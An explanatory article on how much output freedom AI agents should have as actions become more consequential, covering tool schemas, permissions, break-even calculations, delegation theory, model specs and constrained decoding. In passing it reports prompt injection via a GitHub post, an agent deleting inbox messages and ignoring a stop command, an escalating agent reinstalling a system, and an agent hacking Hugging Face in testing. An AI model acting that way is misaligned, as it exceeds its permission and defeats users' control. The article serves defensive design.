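# Output expressiveness and risk in AI agents: how much freedom to allow as actions become more consequential

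## How an agent's output becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model's output describes. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and update records. The model produces only text, and whoever builds the agent decides which text the software will act on. The software might accept any command the model writes, a form with fixed fields, or a choice from a short list. This decision sets the agent's *expressiveness*, which is the range of outputs, and therefore actions, that the system allows.

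Some agent designers argue that an agent's output should be less expressive when a wrong action would have more serious consequences. But an agent that cannot express a harmful action often cannot express some useful ones either. Developers also disagree about whether safety should come mainly from restricting output, checking proposed actions before they run, or relying on the model's own judgement.

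### From text to effect

A language model works with tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or piece of a word in a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses them. Software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and converts it into tokens. The model produces new tokens a few at a time, and software turns them back into text. That text is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message without a tool request. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool requests.

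*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that the model emits a request and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers perform the operation. A model therefore needs a tool to send an email rather than just describe sending one.

Ordinary code turns an agent's output into an action. A *tool call* is an output that names one of the functions offered by the developer and fills in its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes a routine of about a dozen lines that extracts the name and arguments from the model's output. If the name is "send_email", the routine passes the recipient and body to the application's mail function, which sends the message. The routine doesn't check whether sending it is a good idea. An unrecognized name raises an error. If the mail function were replaced with one that removes files, the same code would delete files.

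The model receives a *schema* for each tool it may call. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each field may take. The schema for a weather tool in OpenAI's guide has a location field, which can be any text, and a unit field, which must be celsius or fahrenheit.

### One refund at six levels of expressiveness

Suppose an online shop runs a refund assistant. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up orders, emails customers and can instruct the payment service to refund the card used for the order. It can also make a *hand-off*, an output in which the agent declines to act and passes the case to a person. A customer writes that one of the two glass jugs in her order arrived broken and that she wants her money back for it. The jugs cost £30 each, so the right action is to refund £30 on that order.

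At the widest level, the model writes shell commands, which are typed instructions for operating a computer. It would write one command to find the order in the shop's database and another to make the payment service return £30. The software would also accept a command that refunds every order from the past week or erases the order records. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), which describes an agent a company built for its own developers, ranks the shell as the agent's most useful and most dangerous tool. The agent needed it to run tests and builds, but could also use it to destroy files or publish unapproved code.

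One step down, the model still writes a program, with loops and conditions, but the program can reach the outside world only through functions the developer has approved. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares office agents, including one built at this level, which ran Python code with no shell or any other channel besides the approved functions. For the jug, the program would look up the order, confirm that it contains two jugs and call the refund function once. A faulty program could call that function a thousand times in a loop, but it could not erase the order records unless an approved function did so.

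With typed tool calls, the model names one function and fills in an order number, an item, an amount and a reason. It can't write a loop, so a thousand mistaken refunds would take a thousand separate calls, each of which the software could inspect. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, lists restricted scope as the safety advantage of predefined calls and poor transfer of information between steps as a disadvantage. Code transfers information well but needs isolation from the rest of the machine. According to the survey, designs have moved from predefined calls towards code, which gives the model more freedom in what it outputs.

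A template leaves the model less to write, because the developer writes the action and the model only fills in the blanks. A refund template might read "Refund item ___ from this order because it arrived ___", where the second blank accepts only "broken" or "incomplete". The software looks up the price, so the template has no blank where the model could enter an amount. OpenAI's guide includes a tool for saving a time that works much like a template. The service accepts only output made up of a month's name, a day, a year and an hour with AM or PM.

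A *fixed menu* is a list of complete actions from which the model can only choose. The shop's menu might offer a full refund of the order, a replacement of the whole order, and a hand-off. The software already knows which order the conversation concerns, so the model does not supply the order number. OpenAI recommends nearly this design, a refund function with no arguments, for applications that already have the order number, although its stated reason is to spare the model work that code can do. No entry on this menu refunds half an order, so the customer with the broken jug cannot get what she asked for, and the best available choice is the hand-off. An agent's *coverage* is the share of legitimate requests for which it can express the right action, and the menu reduces it. In return, the shop gains predictability. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*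 (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts scripted question-answering bots on the lowest of its five levels of autonomy and attributes their low security risk to their narrow behaviour.

At the last level, the assistant only gives advice. It writes to an employee recommending that the shop refund £30 for one jug, and the employee decides whether to make the payment. The model can word its advice freely because no software acts on it.

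These names describe an agent only roughly. Codex's shell tool is formally a typed tool call, whose schema has fields for the command, the working folder and a time limit. But the command field accepts any command, so the tool allows as much as a bare shell. An agent is as expressive as the loosest field of its loosest tool. The developers at Zup found that blocking the tool that deleted files achieved little while the shell stayed available, because a shell command could delete the same files. They concluded that they had to design the restrictions for all the tools together.

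### What a restriction can act on

A developer can limit the refund assistant by restricting the format of its output, the values in that output, the actions it can name, or the permissions of the account that carries out the action. People often confuse these restrictions, which is harmful when someone assumes that a well-formed output is safe.

An agent's output must first be in the right format, because software cannot process what it cannot parse. Most tool calls use JSON, a text format that stores named fields and their values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* distinguishes "JSON mode", which ensures that the text parses, from the stricter feature that holds the output to the developer's schema. JSON mode alone does very little to protect the shop, because a refund request can be valid JSON even if it omits the amount or asks for £30,000 on an order that does not exist. A schema at least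 makes every field compulsory and rules out fields that the developer did not define.

A schema can restrict values too. It can list the permitted values, set a minimum and maximum for a number, or require text to match a pattern. The service can enforce some of these rules during generation by blocking tokens that would break them. The shop could cap the amount at £60 and limit the reason to a short list. But these rules apply only to the output itself, so a pattern that requires an eight-digit order number would still accept another customer's order number. The shop could prevent this by building a new schema for each conversation, with the customer's own orders as the only permitted values. It could not list every customer's orders in a single schema, because OpenAI allows at most 1,000 listed values per schema.

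A model restricted to tool calls can request only the functions on its list, so it cannot request a deletion if the list has no function for deleting orders. OpenAI's service lets a developer narrow the list for a single API request, so the shop could withhold the refund function until the assistant has looked up an order.

Permissions are set outside the model's output, so they hold whatever it writes. The shop can give the assistant a database account that can read orders but not change them, and a payment account that rejects any refund above £100. Permissions are the main protection at the shell level because the other restrictions have little effect there. Codex confines its shell tool with a sandbox, a closed-off environment with rules on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only that tool, and that tools supplied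 by outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Zup's deletion problem arose because the team had removed the name of an action but left the permission in place. Permissions don't prevent every mistake, since an account that can refund £30 on the right order can usually refund it on the wrong one too.

### Consequence

A tool call is only text until it runs, so software can discard it as it would an offensive sentence, but it can't do so once the call has run. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its first reason for treating agents separately from chatbots, because a filter can stop a harmful sentence but cannot restore a file the agent has deleted or recall an email it has sent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a chatbot's failures as informational, since the user can notice the error and discard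 the answer and nothing outside the conversation has changed, whereas an agent's failures are operational and their effects outlast the conversation.

Chatbot users do not always notice errors, and filtering a false sentence is too late once someone has read and believed it. An agent still differs from a chatbot because its software acts on the output without waiting for anyone to read it, and the agent's next steps build on the result. After issuing a mistaken refund, for example, the agent may email the customer to confirm it.

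Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) can cause such mistakes, but they also happen without an attacker. Li and colleagues report that the most common failure in carrying out a sound plan is a wrong argument, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer. They cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test in an emulated environment, where even the safest agent failed in its use of tools 23.9% of the time. Models have changed so much since then that this rate is a poor guide to current agents. Wrong arguments still matter, though, because a wrong account number in the right format passes every format check.

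*Consequence* means how much harm a wrong action does, including its severity, its reach and whether it can be undone. Refunding £30 too much is a mild error, but repeating it on every order for a week gives it wide reach. Emailing one customer's home address to another may cause harm that is both severe and permanent. Published scales measure consequence in slightly different ways. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action by reversibility, scope (whether the effect leaves the user's own files and records) and privilege (whether the action gives another party lasting access). *CASEL* (2026), a proposed controller for agents on long tasks, gives each tool a fixed severity and adjusts it for the number of records or the amount of money. It separately classes actions as read, reversible, compensable or irreversible, and uses that class to decide which precautions are available. Keeping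 the class separate from the severity score makes sense because an action's severity doesn't determine whether it can be reversed.

Reversibility is the hardest of the three to establish. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool doesn't show whether a mistake can be repaired. They set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An internal note on the jug order could meet all three. A refund to the wrong customer fails the second and third, because the money has reached someone outside the shop who may have to cooperate in returning it. At best, the shop can compensate for the error and accept whatever difference remains. Disclosure can't be undone,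 because deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. Even restoring a plain file can go wrong, since the saved copy may overwrite what a colleague added after the agent's edit.

Waghmare and Sufi applied a five-class scale built on these conditions to 536 tools. They put 333 in the lowest class, where read-only calls belong, and 115 in the highest, so agents' actions are not generally irreversible. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who outside might observe a change and who could repair it. Both depend on where the agent runs, so a developer who sorts actions into risk tiers cannot simply copy the classes from a public list.

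## Why higher stakes favour narrower outputs, and when they do not

A developer who has ranked actions by consequence still has to decide whether the ranking should change what the agent can express. The usual argument for narrowing is that a wide range of outputs contains more harmful actions than a narrow one, is impossible to review in advance, and gives a mistaken or manipulated model more options. Freedom also lets the agent handle requests that a narrow format can't, but this benefit stays roughly the same as the stakes rise, while the harm from each error grows. At some level of consequence, the harm therefore outweighs the benefit. The weakest premise in this argument is that the benefit stays the same, though the others also need some qualification.

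### More harmful actions, and no way to list them

With shell commands, the refund assistant could do everything its three-entry menu allows, and it could also erase the order records or refund a week of orders. When one set of outputs contains another, the larger set has at least as many harmful actions, but the shop can't infer from this how often the model will pick one. A model held to the menu might quite often refund £60 for one broken jug, because the full refund is the closest option to what the customer asked for, while a good model with a shell might almost never erase anything. Narrowing the outputs limits how bad an error can get, but the shop has to measure whether it also makes errors rarer.

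The menu is easy to review in advance. An employee can read its three entries and consider what would happen if the assistant picked each one by mistake. A typed refund call with two items, two reasons and any amount up to £60 in whole pence allows 24,000 outputs. That is too many to read, but no single one can cost the shop more than £60. Shell commands cannot be reviewed in either way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the rest, and a command's effect also depends on which files are on the machine.

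The shop could test the agent instead. To be 95% confident that it acts harmfully in fewer than one case in a thousand, the shop needs about 3,000 independent trials with no harmful actions. The trials also have to resemble the requests the agent will receive in use, and an attacker will try to send requests unlike those in the trials.

A wide set of allowed actions also lets a small error grow. *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, a blog post from the United Nations University, describes a hypothetical agent asked to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent tries a script. The script produces an error, so the agent installs a missing component, which conflicts with something else, and eventually the agent decides that only completely reinstalling the system will help. Each step looks reasonable at the time. An agent that could only search and report would have stopped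 at the failed search. The post also cites a security researcher at Meta AI, who said that OpenClaw, a popular agent program, began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

UNU doubts that reminding agents to ask before dangerous actions would solve the problem, because instructions can become less effective over a long chain of steps. It recommends giving agents only the privileges they need and using approval gates, where a proposed action waits until a person, a rule or another model allows it. The post doesn't measure how often reminders fail, so it gives stronger support to the claim that instructions can weaken than to any particular level of restriction.

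The case for narrower outputs is stronger for attacks than for honest mistakes. An attacker who has taken control of the model through prompt injection will pick the most damaging action available, so adding actions can only increase the potential damage or leave it unchanged. But adding actions can make honest mistakes rarer, because the right action is more likely to be available.

### The break-even point

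A small calculation shows how the harm from each error could outweigh the value of freedom. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a free-form refund assistant, which can compose any commands it likes, acts rightly in 95% of cases and harmfully in 1%, and hands off the other 4%. A restricted assistant acts rightly in 80% of cases and harmfully in 0.1%, and hands off the remaining 19.9%. Count each right action as a gain of 1, each wrong action as a loss of H and, for now, each hand-off as zero. The free-form assistant is then worth 0.95 − 0.01H per request, and the restricted one 0.80 − 0.001H. The two are equal when

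0.15 = 0.009H, so H ≈ 16.7.

The shop does better with the free-form assistant when a mistake costs less than the break-even harm, and with the restricted one when it costs more. If a correct action saves £2 of staff time, the break-even harm is about £33. A mistaken £30 refund costs less than that, so the shop should let the assistant handle such refunds freely. If sending a customer's address to a stranger costs £500, the shop should restrict any action that involves addresses.

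Hand-offs usually cost something, because an employee has to read the case and the customer has to wait. If each one costs c, the restricted assistant incurs the cost in 19.9% of cases and the free-form assistant in 4%. The break-even becomes

H = (0.15 + 0.159c) / 0.009.

If c is 0.5, the break-even rises to 25.5, so a shop with few staff and impatient customers should tolerate more risk before it restricts the assistant. But c is a net cost. If the employee completes the refund, the shop still gets the benefit of a right action, minus the employee's time. If that leaves a net gain of 0.5 per hand-off, the break-even falls to 7.8.

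The result is also very sensitive to how well each assistant performs. In the following figures, the cost of a hand-off is again zero, and only one rate changes at a time.

| Change to the invented figures | Break-even H |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.7 |
| Free-form assistant acts harmfully in 0.2% of cases | 150 |
| Free-form assistant acts harmfully in 5% of cases | 3.1 |
| Restricted assistant acts rightly in 90% of cases | 5.6 |

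A better model might lower the free-form harm rate to 0.2%, and a determined attacker might raise it to 5%. Cutting the rate by a factor of five raises the break-even level of harm by a factor of nine, so a developer who restricted one model has reason to reconsider the restriction for the next. If the free-form assistant became as safe as the restricted one, no level of harm would justify the restriction. A menu that covers more legitimate requests sacrifices less usefulness, so it is worth using at lower stakes.

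### When gains grow along with harms

The calculation holds the gain at 1 while H rises. Suppose instead that the shop moves from glass jugs to industrial ovens, and every gain and loss becomes 100 times larger. The free-form assistant is then worth 100 × (0.95 − 0.01H) and the restricted one 100 × (0.80 − 0.001H). The factor of 100 cancels when the shop compares them, so the choice depends only on the ratio of harm to gain. If H was 10 for the jugs, the free-form assistant was the better choice, and it still is for the ovens.

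The economics of *optimal delegation* gives the same result for a more general problem. Someone in charge (the principal) must leave a decision to a better-informed subordinate (the agent, here usually a person) whose preferences differ. The principal can't pay for good decisions and can only choose which decisions to permit, much like a developer writing a schema. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek gave it a general treatment in *Optimal Delegation* (2008) and found that a single range of permitted decisions is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

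In the standard example, the right decision is a number s, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows s and the principal doesn't. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and s, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The agent always prefers s + b, where b is a fixed bias below one half. For the shop, s could be the share of the price a customer should get back, and the agent could be a clerk who wants to refund everyone an extra tenth of the price, so b is 0.1.

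The best rule is a cap on the refund. With a cap at c, the clerk overshoots by b whenever s is below c − b, and picks c in every other case. The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3,

where the first term comes from the clerk's free choices and the second from the capped ones. The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which reaches zero when c = 1 − b. For the generous clerk the best cap is therefore 0.9. It affects customers who deserve between 80% and 100% of their money back. Those near the top of that range get too little, but the clerk would have overpaid many of the others, and 90% is the right refund on average for the group. The expected loss falls from 0.01 without a cap to about 0.0087.

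If every loss is multiplied by a thousand, the slope becomes a thousand times steeper everywhere except at c = 1 − b, where it is still zero, so the best cap stays at 0.9. The best cap depends only on the clerk's bias. A clerk whose preferences are further from the shop's should have a lower cap, and a clerk without any bias doesn't need one. Language models differ from this clerk, since their errors are erratic and they don't always know the right answer. But the example isolates the effect of the stakes, and increasing them proportionally doesn't change the best cap.

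The case for narrowing outputs at high stakes therefore depends on harms growing faster than gains. One common reason they do is that some harms can't be undone. If the assistant hands off a legitimate refund, the customer gets the money a day later, so acting at once saves only a day. If the assistant sends an address to a stranger, it can't take the address back. The harm is greater when the address is more sensitive, but the value of speed stays about the same. This reasoning is weaker when waiting also does harm, such as when a thief is using a stolen card.

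Some losses also prevent any future gains. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bankrupting the shop, the chance of bankruptcy over 10,000 actions is about 63%, even if the average gain per action looks healthy.

Even without the threat of ruin, people who dislike risk treat a large gamble differently from a small one with the same proportions. Suppose the shop has £10,000 and an action gains £10 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses £500 in the other. On average it gains £4.90. A version 19 times larger gains £190 or loses £9,500, and gains £93.10 on average. Many owners would accept only the small gamble. Economists often model such owners by valuing each outcome at the logarithm of the wealth that remains, and on that measure only the small gamble is worth taking.

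Higher stakes also favour narrower outputs because attackers put more effort into richer targets. An agent that can move £300,000 will face more attackers than one that can refund £30, so it will cause harm more often, and each error will do more harm.

A developer can check whether any of these reasons applies. For example, an agent might draft a million-pound bid in a folder only staff can see. Its mistakes are easy to undo and it sends nothing out, so the large sum gives the developer little reason to restrict the agent to a template.

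### "Will not" and "cannot"

Some restrictions hold whatever the model does. Louf, in *The control layer for AI*, distinguishes an agent that "will not" take a forbidden action from one that "cannot". The usual practice, he writes, is to check the model's output and make it try again if the output fails. He considers this a probabilistic "will not", and an inefficient one because of the retries. His company, .txt, sells software that instead blocks the tokens that would express a forbidden action, so it benefits if developers find the distinction persuasive. If the policy caps refunds at $500, the model can only write an amount from 0 to 500, however persuasive the customer's message is.

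The contrast is less clear-cut than Louf suggests. Ordinary code that rejects every refund above $500 after the model has written it guarantees the same limit, although the model may need another attempt. "Will not" fairly describes an instruction in a prompt, or a check by a second model that might misjudge the case.

Louf's examples of coding agents go further than a limit on one number, because what the agent is allowed to do changes as it works. The tool that fetches a file accepts only references that the search tool has already returned, so the agent can't use an invented path. The tool that commits a change requires a passing test for the same file. In another example, an agent reads a public GitHub post containing hidden instructions to fetch files from a private repository. Even if nobody notices the attack, it fails if the agent has no tool that can reach that repository.

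Such restrictions also make the permitted actions easier to inspect. Louf points out that security staff can review the set before release and engineers can compare one version with the next. This benefit doesn't depend on .txt's product, since people can review and compare a short list of actions in an ordinary file in the same way.

But "cannot" applies only to the route the developer has restricted. Zup's coding agent could still delete files through the shell after the team removed its deletion tool. The restriction also covers only what somebody thought to exclude. Louf concedes that a well-formed output can still describe an illegal discount, and his remedy is to define the permitted decisions more precisely. That moves some of the risk from the model to the person who writes the definition. His essay does not test .txt's software. He cites attacks on other systems to show the need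 for it, including one that manipulated GPT-4o's choice of tool with 96.7% success, but GPT-4o is now an old model.

### The case for judgement

OpenAI draws nearly the opposite lesson from rising stakes. On 29 October 2026, it published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Agents often meet such situations because users leave out details. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent should fill in those details itself while carefully controlling the side effects.

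OpenAI explains its reasoning in a passage from the new version, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not fully anticipate, which is where they most need its abilities. The same objection applies to a fixed menu, since its author has to anticipate the cases too. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Its compromise is for the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide.

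Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* says that an agent asked to book a business trip to London should first propose definite limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must then keep to them even if exceeding them would serve the user. In another of the article's examples, a user wants a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. A schema would do little to prevent the lie, because the agent has to write to the airline in ordinary language and the message field can hold a false statement as easily as a true one.

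OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the October 2026 version, the principle on controlling and communicating side effects applies at the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. It was previously at the root level, where no user or developer could override it. thezvi regrets the demotion, although he mentions that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, identified no functional change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI added clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. One root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

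Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate around. It asks Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions during autonomous work, reasoning that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. thezvi sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the two companies still ask for much the same behaviour on irreversible actions.

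These documents set out the companies' aims, and neither measures how often a model meets them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. CNA also notes that the revision followed OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. That incident is serious evidence against relying on judgement alone. Commercial interest also counts against the companies' position, as it does against .txt's argument, because both companies sell models and customers have more use for a model they can trust with wide freedom.

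OpenAI combines judgement with fixed limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the company's approach to minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of actions. The 2025 Model Spec acknowledged that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), about the company's always-on agents, describes rules for taking action and a separate check before the agents act. In the refund calculation, a shop can both improve the agent's judgement, which lowers the 1% harm rate, and set a cap, which lowers H.

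A limit that depends on the model's judgement is easier to override than one imposed by removing a tool, and this can be good or bad. thezvi discusses a user who has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model checks with her and orders it if she says she wants it anyway. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly. Removing the ordering tool would do that, but it would also prevent the model from ordering cupcakes for her child's class.

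### When doing nothing causes the harm

Suppose the refund assistant notices that a fault in the shop's email system is sending each customer somebody else's address. It should stop the outgoing mail, but its menu of actions doesn't include that, and nobody reads its hand-offs to staff at three in the morning. In this high-stakes case, the narrow menu causes harm because it prevents the assistant from stopping the leak.

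The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated the general problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the *law of requisite variety*. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to hold an outcome steady. If each response can correct only one kind of disturbance, a regulator with three responses can correct at most three kinds, so it must fail at nine if there are twelve. Ashby's version is slightly more general, because it assumes only that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes. Twelve disturbances and three responses then produce at least four outcomes, when the goal is one.

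Defenders of narrow outputs can reply that the law applies to the whole system, and a person who receives a hand-off can supply the responses the agent lacks. This works if the person can act before the harm occurs. Defenders can also reply that the missing response is often simple. For example, a developer could add "Stop all outgoing mail" to the menu. It has no blanks to fill in, and using it by mistake would only delay the shop's mail. Developers can add entries like this for foreseeable emergencies, and a general stop will help in some that nobody foresaw. It won't help when stopping makes things worse or when the agent has to invent a remedy.

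The break-even calculation should also include omissions. Suppose that in 0.5% of requests the restricted assistant hands off a case and help comes too late, causing the same harm H as a wrong action, while the free-form assistant would have handled the case properly. The restricted assistant's harm rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the break-even value of H rises from 16.7 to 37.5. If such cases make up 0.9% of requests or more, the restricted assistant does at least as much harm as the free-form one and is not the better choice at any value of H.

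Trained judgement can have the same problem. The 2025 Model Spec told models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That is sensible if doing nothing leaves matters as they are, but it can be wrong once a harmful process is under way.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A narrow set of outputs can also let a harmful action through. In a Model Spec example reported by Clubic, a user allows the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. One month the supplier's bank details change. The payment is within the limit and the new account number may be valid, but the model should stop, because fraudsters who pose as suppliers often begin by asking to change the account.

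A more restricted payment tool would prevent this fraud. If the tool had no field for bank details and always paid the account on file, the fraud would fail every time, whereas nobody can guarantee that a model would always catch it. The agent would then have to hand off any genuine change of account, which would be a minor inconvenience for most companies. However, the developer has to know about the fraud before designing the tool.

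Other cases are harder to fix in this way. thezvi describes a user who asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for less than $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy, so the model should raise the allergy before ordering. thezvi finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally contains peanuts and someone with that allergy would rarely order it, but he accepts the broader point. The user's permission covers every dish under $20, and the allergy that makes one of them dangerous is mentioned only in an email about a different meal. A developer could add a rule about allergies, but would then need others for religious diets, medicines and anything else an inbox might reveal.

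Narrowing the output can even cause this kind of error. A restriction may do no harm if it keeps the right answer available, but if it removes that answer, the model has to choose a substitute, such as the £60 refund for one broken jug. An option to hand off the case gives the model a better choice, though the model still needs enough judgement to use it.

The restriction at least limits the loss when that judgement fails. A fake supplier who deceives the model can take at most $5,000 per invoice. But forty invoices just below the limit would bring in almost $200,000, so the company also needs a cap on the monthly total.

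## Restricting output as it is generated, and the cost to reasoning

A company can build a payment limit into a model's output with *constrained decoding*, which blocks certain tokens as the model generates text. Louf's company sells software based on this technique. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether constrained decoding makes a model's answers worse.

### How the mask works

Constrained decoding starts from a grammar, a set of rules that determines which outputs are allowed. The developer usually supplies a schema, and software translates it into a grammar. For simple formats, the software then turns the grammar into a *finite automaton*, a set of states that each list the allowed next tokens and the state each token leads to. If the output must be "approve" or "refuse" and each letter is a token, only "a" or "r" can come first, and only "p" can follow "a". For nested formats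 such as JSON, the software must also track open brackets.

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software looks up the allowed tokens for the current state and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This filter is the *mask*. The remaining probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so the software renormalises them, dividing each one by their total. It then picks a token and moves to the next state. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use a formula that amounts to

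P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if token t is allowed, and 0 if it is not,

where P(t) is the model's original probability for t, given all the text so far, and Z is the sum of P over the allowed tokens. The model gets no signal that the mask has blocked anything. It continues from whichever token the software picked.

### A refund capped at £500

Suppose a furniture shop caps its assistant's refunds at £500. A customer bought a table for £800 and a lamp for £80, and the lamp arrived broken. The assistant has confused the two items, so the model gives a probability of 0.6 to 800, 0.3 to 80 and 0.1 to 50. If each amount is a single token, the mask removes 800 and leaves a total probability of Z = 0.4. The probability of 80 rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and that of 50 to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The assistant can no longer refund £800 and is more likely to refund the correct £80.

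Even with the mask, the assistant is still confused, and it may refund £80 and then send a courier to collect the table. Without the mask, it would probably have asked for £800, the payment service would have rejected the request, and an employee could have looked into the case. With the mask, the shop's records show an ordinary refund within the limit. The shop could still get a warning by logging Z, since a value of 0.4 means that the model put 60% of its probability on forbidden amounts, but this requires access to the model's probabilities.

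The result also depends on how the vocabulary splits numbers. If each digit is a separate token, the first digit is 8 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The mask allows both, because 80 is below the cap. Once the model has written "80", the mask blocks another zero, so the number has to end there. The assistant refunds £80 with probability 0.9 and £50 with probability 0.1, because all the probability of the forbidden £800 has moved to £80, which begins with the same digits.

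*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes this kind of distortion to the mask removing tokens that would immediately break the grammar without accounting for where the remaining tokens lead. Other methods try to preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to complete outputs, which in this example would restore the 0.75 and 0.25. Computing those probabilities exactly is intractable for realistic formats, so these methods approximate them.

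### Why a schema needs a hand-off value

Now suppose the table broke. The customer is owed £800, so the agent should hand the case to an employee who can approve a refund of that size. If the schema has only one field, for an amount up to £500, the mask forces a refund of £80 or £50 even when the model correctly assigns the highest probability to 800. The schema should therefore accept "hand off" as an alternative to an amount.

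Adding this value doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 800, 0.2 to 80, 0.1 to 50 and 0.1 to handing off, and each is a single token. Once the mask blocks 800, the £80 refund has a probability of 0.5 and the hand-off only 0.25. The mask scales up every permitted output by the same factor, so it doesn't favour the safe one. The prompt should tell the model about the cap and when to hand off, and the shop should test whether the model hands off in those cases.

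Another solution is to let the model write 800 and have ordinary code send any case with an amount above the cap to an employee. No excessive payment goes through, and the employee can see what the model proposed.

### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A *format constraint* fixes the structure of the output, for example a JSON object whose answer field can hold any text. A *validity constraint* adds something the developer knows about possible answers, such as that the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A *reasoning constraint* restricts the steps that lead to the answer, for instance by making the model begin with a particular sentence.

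They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer as long as the grammar allows that answer. The proof is short. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each of these by its own Z, which is never more than 1, so

P_C(right answer) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(right answer),

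where T is the number of tokens in the answer. The probability rises if the mask blocks any token that the model might have written along the way, and otherwise stays the same. If the grammar forbids the right answer, its probability falls to zero, however confident the model was.

The digit-by-digit refund illustrates the formula. For 80, the mask blocks nothing until the third step, where the model had a two-in-three chance of adding another zero. Z is therefore 1/3 at that step, and the probability of 80 rises from 0.3 to 0.9. For 50, every Z is 1, so the probability stays at 0.1.

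The guarantee doesn't cover whether the refund is correct. Suppose, in the same example, that the right refund was £50 because the lamp was only slightly damaged. Without the mask, 60% of attempts would have ended in a rejected request for £800 and 30% in a wrong payment of £80. With the mask, 90% end in a wrong payment of £80. The mask triples the rate of wrong payments without making the right refund any more or less likely.

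A business rule also differs from the validity constraints in the paper's mathematics and letter tests because it can exclude the right answer. Answers in the mathematics competition always lie between 0 and 999, so enforcing that range can't exclude the right one. A £500 cap reflects the shop's policy, and the right refund may exceed it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their claim on eleven open-weight models. Ten of them, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, solved problems that included school mathematics, competition mathematics, and joining the last letters of four or eight names. The eleventh only extracted final answers from other models' reasoning. With the same prompt and expected format, masking for both format and validity matched or beat unmasked generation.

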